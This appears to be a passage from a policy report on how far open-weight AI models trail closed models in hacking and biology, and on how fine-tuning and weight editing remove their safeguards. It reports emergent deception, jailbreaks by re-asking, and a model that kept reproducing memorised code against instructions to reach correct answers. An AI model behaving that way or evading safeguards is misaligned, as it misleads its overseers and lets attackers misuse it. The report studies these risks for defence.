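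Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and outsiders can measure the lag only from a model's public release. If a company used a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matched it four months after release, the company would have had seven months to prepare, but outsiders would have measured a lag of four. A regulator could learn the earlier date by requiring developers to report when an internal model first crosses a threshold.

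## How far open models trail in hacking and biology

A six-month lag in general ability is a poor guide to danger if open models catch up sooner in the abilities that could cause a catastrophe. Government institutes have measured the lag in hacking several times, and most of their results were between three and seven months. No estimate in months exists for biology, where defences take longest to build.

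### Short tasks and simulated networks

AISI's July 2026 figure of four to seven months combines two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular hacking skill. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security background, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

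AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

The other kind of test is a simulated company network. In "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a network of about 20 machines and must complete a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, matching Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best closed models for hacking. The range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better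 than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. A model may stall because it lacks the skill for the next step, or because it loses track of a long job. Better software around the model might fix the second problem, and a determined user would then get further than AISI did.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ. Someone using the cheaper model can afford many more attempts, but extra attempts do not help with a step the model cannot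 do.

CAISI reached a similar answer with different tests. It fitted a separate index to hacking benchmarks alone and placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, about four months behind. The same report shows how far GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models of the time. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 recent flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser and awards points for progress towards an exploit, meaning a working attack on the flaw. CTF Archive is a collection of practice puzzles for hackers.

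| Score (per cent) | GLM-5.2 (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Claude Mythos Preview (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards for these tests, so the scores measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. An attacker who cannot get past a closed developer's filters might find GLM-5.2 more useful than GPT-5.5 despite its lower scores.

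### The Kimi K3 assessment

In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a week after Moonshot AI introduced it and a few days before the company planned to publish the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) called the results preliminary because the way Moonshot AI hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4 per cent on the same benchmark in an earlier CAISI report, so a difference of two or three points probably means little. The top closed American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). These scores include partial progress. Counting only full control of the target, Kimi K3 succeeded on none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models succeeded on an average of 20.

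On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while two of the closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

### One success or reliable success

That single completion makes the lag hard to state as one number. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in April 2026, and Kimi K3 finished it in July, so the lag in first completion was about three months. The lag in average progress was longer, because an open model that usually gets 17 steps in is well behind closed models that usually get almost to the end. The lag in reliability could not yet be measured in July, because no open model in the assessment came close to finishing six times out of ten.

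Which of these matters depends on what one is afraid of. Suppose a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, and 22 attempts give 90 per cent. At the price of a GLM-5.2 run, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. A closed model that succeeds seven times in ten has a 91 per cent chance in two attempts. The closed model is far more reliable, but the difference would matter little to an attacker who needs only one break-in and can keep trying. The lag to first completion is the better measure of the risk from such an attacker.

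Other attacks require several successes at once. Disabling five separate power companies on the same night requires all five break-ins to work. If each independently has a one in ten chance of working, the chance that all five work is one in 100,000. If each has a seven in ten chance, it is about 17 per cent. A government planning an attack for a particular day also needs reliability. For dangers of this kind, the lag that matters is the time until open models match closed models' success rate, and the date of an open model's first success is of little use.

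The Last Ones also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers planted a route through it. On a defended network, a failed attempt may alert the staff, who can then close the way in, so later attempts are less likely to work. The three-month figure is therefore a fair estimate for small, badly defended organisations but too short for well-defended ones.

Ten attempts are also very few. If the true success rate is one in ten, a batch of ten would contain no successes about a third of the time, and the institutes would then have recorded no completion in July. The result is compatible with true success rates from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. It is good evidence that an open model can do the whole task, but it is too imprecise to base a schedule on.

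### GLM-5.3 and the autumn estimates

Open-weight models caught up on building complete exploits within weeks of the Kimi K3 assessment. Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. They describe Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, as the first model able to do this, so the lag between the two announcements was about four months.

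They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and wants mandatory testing of open ones, so the company has an interest in this result. But others have found much the same. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

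GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests but did not match it, according to *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026). Epoch's researchers got GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox by working from published fixes but could not get it to do the same with Chrome, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

Long attacks remained harder for GLM-5.3. Irregular, a company that evaluates the security abilities of AI models, tested it on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, each with several stages that depend on one another. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months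 before GLM-5.3. This is only a rough estimate of the lag, but it agrees with AISI's finding that open models trail by more on long attacks than on short tasks.

GLM-5.3 is smaller than GLM-5.2 as well as stronger. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* lists 750 billion parameters for GLM-5.2, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists 320 billion for GLM-5.3. At the same numerical precision, GLM-5.3 needs less than half the memory, so more people can run it on their own machines.

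Epoch's index of hacking ability gives a longer lag. According to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3 scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. The comparison depends on the date from which the lag is counted. Six to seven months before the model's launch in August was January or February 2026, about when Opus 4.6 came out. Six to seven months before 16 October, when Epoch published the estimate, was between mid-March and mid-April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. On the second reading, the lag at launch was only four to five months, and the rest is time that passed afterwards. This reading fits Anthropic's tests better, and it also fits CAISI's finding that the weaker GLM-5.2 had already reached the level of Opus 4.6.

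Another estimate of the lag compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. With help from ten security professionals, researchers estimated how long 291 hacking tasks take a human expert, then found the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. This was 3.2 hours for the best models of early 2026. GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, trailed the closed frontier by 5.7 months on this measure, according to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a repost of Jack Clark's newsletter.

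| Measure | Open model | Closed model at that level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, first completion | Kimi K3 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 3 |
| AISI's short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| CAISI's hacking index | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| Full exploits, first appearance | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 |
| AISI's short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
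| Length of task | GLM-5 | Closed frontier | 5.7 |
| Epoch's hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | 6 to 7 |
| The Last Ones, average progress | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

A reasonable estimate is that open models acquire a new hacking skill four to five months after closed models do, and need another two or three months before they can sustain a long attack. This lag is a little shorter than the lag in general ability, but the ranges overlap so much that the difference may not be real.

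Some factors could make the true lag shorter than these figures. AISI did little to draw out the open models' full abilities and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI and AISI also tested the models as published, but an attacker could train one further for hacking.

Memorised code is harder to account for. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, code memorised in training contributed to the answer, because a model that remembers the original program can see what has changed. Irregular found that closed models also used memorised code. If memorisation helps open and closed models equally, their scores are too high but the measured lag is about right.

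In another test, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce memorised code, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. This is one of the few findings about open models that bears on misalignment as well as misuse. Hacking ability also matters for both, since a system with its own aims might use it to escape control.

### What is known about biology

No comparable estimate exists for biology. Researchers have compared open and closed models on biology-related questions, but those comparisons do not establish how many months open models trail in dangerous ability.

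CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes two general science benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 (90.9) and a little below GPT-5.5 (95.5). On FrontierScience, which has olympiad problems in the same subjects, it scored 74.5, against 79.0 for GPT-5.5, 79.5 for Opus 4.8 and 83.0 for Mythos Preview. Given margins of error of about three points on each score, the open model nearly matched the closed models on sale. But neither benchmark covers making weapons, and GPQA is now so easy for the best models that it barely distinguishes between them.

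CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results don't measure dangerous knowledge.

The closest thing to an estimate of the lag comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and dual-use biology. SaferAI judged the model to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web. This judgement indicates only the rough size of the lag and is not specific to biology.

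SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and compared them with the leading closed and open models. GPT-5.5 was the best or among the best on expert-level biology questions, and it outscored every human expert. Its results on longer tasks, which require carrying out work instead of answering questions, were strong but less conclusive. If this kind of knowledge spreads as general ability does, open models would have reached the same level about six months later, around October. That estimate extrapolates from other subjects, and the lag in biology could be longer if open developers have less of the relevant data, or shorter if much of the knowledge is in published papers that every developer trains on.

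Even a good measurement would probably cover only part of the danger. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, automatically graded question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders can easily compare only these evaluations across companies and over time, so any lag they calculated would be a lag in answering questions. Making a pathogen also takes laboratory work. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, describes the gap between what AI can compute and what a laboratory can carry out as a significant constraint. An open model could therefore match closed models on every question set and still give an amateur less help than the scores suggest.

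Besides chatbots, biologists use bio-foundation models, which learn from biological data such as DNA and protein sequences. Many of these models already have open weights. A careful company that leads in language models has no lead over a tool that anyone can download. The first premise of the leader-only strategy, that dangerous capabilities appear first at the leader, is weakest for these tools.

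This could change, since NTI expects data shortages to widen the gap between open and proprietary biological AI. Developers can also leave hazardous data out of training, but it is unclear how well this works against someone determined to retrain the model, according to *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025).

The exact lag matters less for planning in biology than in hacking, because the main biological defences take years to build whether open models trail by three months or ten. The more important unknown is when any model, open or closed, first gives an amateur substantial help.

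### Tests that would settle the matter

The institutes already have most of what they need to measure the gap in hacking. They could run GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open models of the autumn, on The Last Ones network and report how often each finishes. About 60 attempts per model would usually be enough to tell a 10 per cent success rate from a 30 per cent one, which at $85 each would cost about $5,000 per model. The best closed models already average 28.5 of the 32 steps, so this network will soon be too easy to show how far ahead they are. A harder network with active defenders would be a better test, and the institutes should record when the first closed model and the first open model reach a given success rate on it.

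Measuring the lag in biology needs more work. An organisation such as SecureBio could give the same private questions to every leading open and closed model within weeks of its release. It would first have to remove the open models' refusals, so that a refusal did not count as ignorance, and then grade the answers for accuracy. That would measure the lag in knowledge. To learn whether the knowledge helps anyone, researchers would need controlled trials in which volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks with an open model, a closed model or only a search engine. These trials are slow, and better open models would probably be available by the time one finished.

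## What fine-tuning removes and whether safeguards can resist it

The lag shows when open models gain a dangerous ability, but whether users can get a model to use that ability depends on how well its model-level safeguards survive release. Ordinary safety training has not lasted in nearly every experiment so far. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better, but only against some dangers.

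### Why refusals are easy to train away

Refusal training is a small, late adjustment to a model that learned most of what it knows in pretraining, its first and longest stage of training. It teaches the model when to decline a request but leaves its knowledge of biology or software in place, so someone who wants that knowledge only has to change the refusal behavior. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper that calls this kind of late change a "wrapper" around abilities that stay much the same.

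The person removing the safeguard also has the advantage of time. They can experiment on private machines for as long as they like without risking an account ban, and they need to succeed only once.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few hostile examples, or even on harmless ones, weakened a model's safety training. The same year, Lermen and colleagues retrained Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, and the share of unsafe requests the models refused in their tests fell from 100 per cent to about 1 per cent, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025). For the largest of these models, the computing cost less than $200, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Another group removed GPT-4's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so closed models are vulnerable too. But the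 developer of a closed model can screen the data that customers upload or withdraw the service, and neither is possible once the weights are public.

Most people who want a model without safeguards no longer need to remove them themselves. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Users repackaged each model 2.4 times on average. Three accounts produced 52 per cent of the 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory than the originals, so Hugging Face could take about half of the copies off its site by closing those accounts. The paper also identifies 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used models of this kind, and classifies 25 per cent of them, about 400, as explicitly malicious.

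### Measuring the safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, set out to measure it. Ideally they would have asked each model realistic dangerous questions and had experts grade the answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one would itself be a hazard. They used an estimate instead:

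effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the model's score on multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. A model scores zero overall if it always refuses or knows nothing useful.

The researchers applied this to Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Most of the Llama models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous biology requests with their safeguards intact, and with up to 95 per cent once the safeguards were removed. Their accuracy hardly changed, so the safety training had made the models refuse requests without removing their knowledge.

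Accuracy on biology rose with size, from about 55 per cent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 per cent for the largest. If both complied with 95 per cent of requests after the safeguards came off, they would score

0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52 and 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81

With safeguards in place, nearly every Llama model scored below 0.05, regardless of size. The safety gap therefore widens as models grow, and a developer that tests only its finished model, with safeguards in place, will miss this. When the toolkit was released, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their models with the safeguards removed.

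The estimate is better evidence of this trend than of how much real help a model would give. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the same biology questions, so the smallest model's 55 per cent may reflect very little knowledge. Measured from that baseline, the large model's advantage is much bigger than the formula gives. But the formula could also overstate the danger, because a model may do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones used in their place. Both model families date from 2024.

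Removing safeguards by fine-tuning also made the models' answers to harmless questions worse, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, although larger models lost less. Editing the weights directly, without any training, caused almost no loss of quality, so attackers can get a model that is both compliant and competent.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI retrained it with its own methods to try to make it as dangerous as possible. Those methods are probably better than most attackers could manage. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the test, which assumed a skilled attacker who had at least a million dollars for computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

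After retraining, the model refused close to 0 per cent of unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests. The researchers then tried the harder task of increasing its ability in biology and hacking.

Biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model had stopped refusing and could search the web. On long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained one beat the researchers' approximate baseline for human experts. The retrained model still fell well short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Extra training barely improved its hacking. Neither gpt-oss nor o3, the closed OpenAI model used for comparison, could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

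Overall, the retrained gpt-oss was less capable than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" risk level in its Preparedness Framework. On SecureBio's external tests, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available from open models, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

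OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but it published enough evidence for others to judge it. The reassurance depended entirely on the model's limited capabilities. Its safeguards made no difference in the worst case, because the researchers removed them almost completely. Such reassurance lasts only until models become more capable. Eleven months later, Kimi K3 completed a full attack on a different simulated network, as the British and American institutes found. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models could eventually reach the High level, and that developers should watch the absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

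The study is still a good template for the worst-case tests that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends. A developer that tests only the released version learns only how the model behaves when users don't modify it.

### Safety lost by accident

People can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, one from Meta and one from Mistral AI, on two popular collections of ordinary questions and answers that contained nothing about safety. They gave each model 440 unsafe requests covering subjects such as hate speech, crime and unqualified medical advice. Every fine-tuned version fulfilled substantially more of these requests than the original model.

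The size of the effect depended partly on chance. The researchers repeated each training run five times, changing only the random numbers used in training. In the most extreme case, one version of the Meta model fulfilled 73 per cent of the unsafe requests and another 82 per cent, though both were trained on the same data. A company that tests one version and then trains another in the same way could deploy a less safe model than the one it tested.

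To find the cause, the researchers also fine-tuned the Meta model on its own answers to the same questions, and it lost far less of its safety training. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from new material, and little from retraining itself. This is a problem for businesses, which usually fine-tune a model because they have material it has not seen. Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers don't know about the problem.

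The damage is less consistent among altered models that people have published. In November 2026, *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) examined public Hugging Face models derived from two small originals, one Llama and one Qwen. It ran more than 12,000 prompts and scored each model on refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with hacking, answering harmless requests and general ability.

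| Average change from the original (points out of 100) | Eight Llama models | Four Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Safety with harmful requests | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| Safety with hacking requests | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Willingness to answer harmless requests | +2.6 | −20.1 |
| General ability | −9.5 | −9.2 |

Han and Takahashi describe the result as "not a uniform safety collapse". Changes in the Llama models' safety scores ranged from a loss of 17.5 points to a gain of 6.2. The largest loss was for the raw model that preceded Meta's instruction training, so it is not really an altered version. Without it, the average loss falls to about 3 points. On average, the Qwen models were no less safe with harmful requests but refused harmless ones much more often.

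These results are compatible with those of Fraser and colleagues, who controlled what went into each model. Han and Takahashi studied a mixture that included guardrail models as well as versions trained on harmful data, and they favoured models with good documentation, which careful people are more likely to write. Their safety score may also be insensitive. A Llama version whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points. Either the small original model refused less than expected, or averaging over five sets of prompts hides much of the change.

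Han and Takahashi also built a small patch that restores some refusals without retraining. On the Llama models, it raised the safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the average loss. A company that downloads someone else's model could use the patch, but a person who wants an unsafe model would not. Han and Takahashi do not claim that it resists tampering.

Nobody can test every altered model. Casper and colleagues point out that there are thousands and that tampering tests take a lot of computing. Sites such as Hugging Face already struggle to find models that break their rules. A developer may know how safe its own release is, while people use altered copies whose safety nobody has measured.

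### Hacking tasks that models do not refuse

An attacker may not need to remove a model's safeguards to use it for hacking. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers used public jailbreaks, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step.

AISI reports that its hacking evaluations of recent open models were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused, mainly when a task required working out how a program worked without its source code, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. In OpenAI's study, the unaltered gpt-oss never refused a hacking test, and the closed o3 refused 0.7 per cent of the time.

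The likely reason is that legitimate and criminal hacking look alike, as Uren said of the criminal who posed as a security tester. A model that declined every exploit would be useless to the people who defend networks, and refusal training mostly catches requests with an openly stated bad purpose. So the safety gap for hacking may be small, but only because the released model already helps with hacking.

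Refusals matter more in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, though still much more often than American ones. The Next Web reported that SaferAI found the model refused none of its dual-use biology tasks. The results probably differ because SaferAI chose different tasks. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on misuse because it tried only to persuade the model with prompts and did not alter it.

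### Honesty and acceptance of oversight

For misalignment, refusals matter less than whether retraining also undoes the traits that make a model trustworthy when its user means well. These traits include honesty and acceptance of oversight, meaning that the model lets people monitor, correct or shut it down.

The best evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, telling users to electrocute themselves and arguing for eradicating humanity. Other researchers have since produced the same effect by training models on bad advice, and even on data in which each example looks innocuous.

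Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They tested each model for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and dangerous content, and left out prompts on the subject of the training data. They measured the change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

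A shift of 0 means that the behaviour was no more common than before, and a shift of 1 means that it became universal.

| Model | Average shift over all behaviours | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Deception rose more consistently than any other behaviour. Gemma 4 became much more deceptive but barely changed on the other behaviours. These figures need careful interpretation because the models gave deceptive answers in 46 to 70 per cent of cases before any fine-tuning. If a model started at 50 per cent, a shift of 0.425 would take it to about 71 per cent. A model that has lost knowledge can also give wrong answers that look like lies. Domingues and colleagues measured general ability separately and think lost knowledge does not explain the results, though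 Ministral's general ability fell by nearly seven points, which may account for part of its deception score.

Qwen3.8 hardly changed on any dataset. Some models may resist the effect, or the fine-tuning method may have reached only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, in which case another method might give a different result. The researchers trained each model on each dataset only once, so they cannot say how much the results depend on chance.

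Retraining alone did not cause the effect. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers trained a second version of each model on the same prompts with good answers, and these versions scored near zero. Fraser and colleagues, however, found that models became less safe even after harmless training. The data may explain the difference. The good answers in this study were deliberately well-behaved, while the ordinary question-and-answer collections in theirs did nothing to reinforce the safety training.

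Two other studies suggest that the bad behaviour was already latent in the models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces it to a pattern of internal activity that exists before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to an untouched model made the model misaligned without any retraining. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would later answer badly. If these findings hold for larger models, safety training discourages a bad persona that the model can still adopt, much as refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Blocking the pattern could help a careful developer, but it offers no protection when the person fine-tuning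 the model chooses not to use it.

None of the eight behaviours covers whether a model accepts oversight, meaning that it lets people correct it or turn it off. The closest evidence is a 2025 finding, cited by Domingues and colleagues, that models trained on insecure code tended towards control-seeking behaviour and privacy violations. Most of this research grades models' answers to questions, and a model that writes about seizing control has not tried to do so. The studies give good reason to think that fine-tuning can undo a model's honesty, but only weak evidence that it can undo acceptance of oversight.

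Criminals have an obvious motive to remove refusals but little reason to want a model that deceives them. If open developers had adopted the leader's work on honesty, more copies would therefore keep it than would keep the leader's refusal training. The more likely failure is that an operator fine-tunes a capable model on careless data and never checks its general conduct. Even the original eight-question test might miss this. The eight models trained on insecure code averaged zero on it, although their discrimination scores had risen.

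### Training meant to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to train models so that later attempts to fine-tune away their safeguards fail. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates hostile fine-tuning before release and trains the model to keep refusing after these simulated attacks. Another method, SEAM, aims to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability, so that the attacker is left with a useless model.

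Both defences assume that an attacker will retrain the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tests known attacks that need no training. The more effective one edits the weights directly. The table shows how it affected an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three standard sets of harmful requests.

| Harmful requests answered, before and after the attack (per cent) | Ordinary safety training | SEAM | TAR |
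|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 to 85 | 2 to 73 | 5 to 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 to 97 | 0 to 96 | 4 to 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 to 97 | 1 to 93 | 29 to 33 |

SEAM offered almost no protection. TAR held up better, but the attacked model still answered most of the AdvBench requests. Elsewhere, the same paper reports TAR figures of 68 per cent on AdvBench and 77 per cent on HarmBench for what appears to be the same test. If those figures are right, BeaverTails is the only benchmark on which TAR clearly held up.

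Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of 96 variations of the attack worked, which favours the attacker. A more realistic attacker would try fewer, but ten well-chosen variations achieved on average 85 per cent of the full effect.

TAR's partial success follows weaker results in earlier tests. According to O'Brien and colleagues, two other groups found that TAR struggled against fine-tuning, the attack it was meant to resist, and made models less fluent and less capable. Kuo and colleagues propose an additional kind of training that cuts the success of their attacks by 10 to 20 per cent, but an attacker can still rephrase failed requests or alter the model again.

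All of these defences try to make refusals harder to remove from a model that still contains the dangerous knowledge, so an attacker who finds one method they don't block can access all of it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The other approach is to keep the model from learning the material in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some of them, they first filtered out biology documents that might help with weapons. The filter looked for suspicious terms, and in one version a small AI model then reviewed part of the flagged material. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

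They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process) of the relevant scientific text. The models still did poorly on the biology questions, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps, and often far fewer. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, so a business could adapt a filtered model without accidentally undoing the filtering.

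O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a late-stage training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless fine-tuning | No change | Failed quickly |
| Long fine-tuning on the missing subject | Resisted | Failed |
| Giving the model a document that contains the answer | Failed | Resisted |
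| Fine-tuning and a document together | Failed | Failed |

The two methods compensate for each other's weaknesses, and models with both did best overall, but the combined attack in the last row defeated every defence. The researchers also tried training models on false information about biological threats, which should have made the truth harder to learn. This did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores.

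How much the failure with documents matters depends on the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous document, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. This is partly right, but a novice may not understand the document, and language models are good at explaining difficult papers. Filtering probably protects best against amateurs who do not know what to look for, and would do much less against a state laboratory with its own data.

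OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is less encouraging. The company filtered the model's training data for hazardous biology and halved the amount of several biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained on the full amount, and found similar scores on biology. This is probably because a model can learn a subject from half the usual text. O'Brien and colleagues filtered much more strictly. Their strongest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of all documents, most of which cannot have been dangerous.

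Both studies leave open whether strict filtering would work at the frontier. O'Brien and colleagues trained models that are tiny by current standards, and tested their factual knowledge with questions that stand in for dangerous ones. A much stronger model might work out missing facts from what it knows about related subjects. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is specialised, so a developer can leave it out without making the model useless to most customers, whereas hacking ability grows out of ordinary programming skill, which customers want. Leaving documents out will not make a model honest, because honesty is not a body of knowledge.

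Filtering is a leader-only strategy's best hope for making the leader's safety work survive in other people's models. The leader could publish its filters, and any open developer that used them would pass the protection on to every copy. But the developer has to decide to use them before pretraining begins. Filtering can't repair models that are already public, and one capable open model trained without it would give attackers what they need.

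### What would show that a safeguard lasts

Safeguards would be durable if the cheapest way around them cost about as much as getting the same help without the model, for example by hiring an expert. The cheapest successful attack is a better measure than an average over many failed attempts, because one person who succeeds can share the result.

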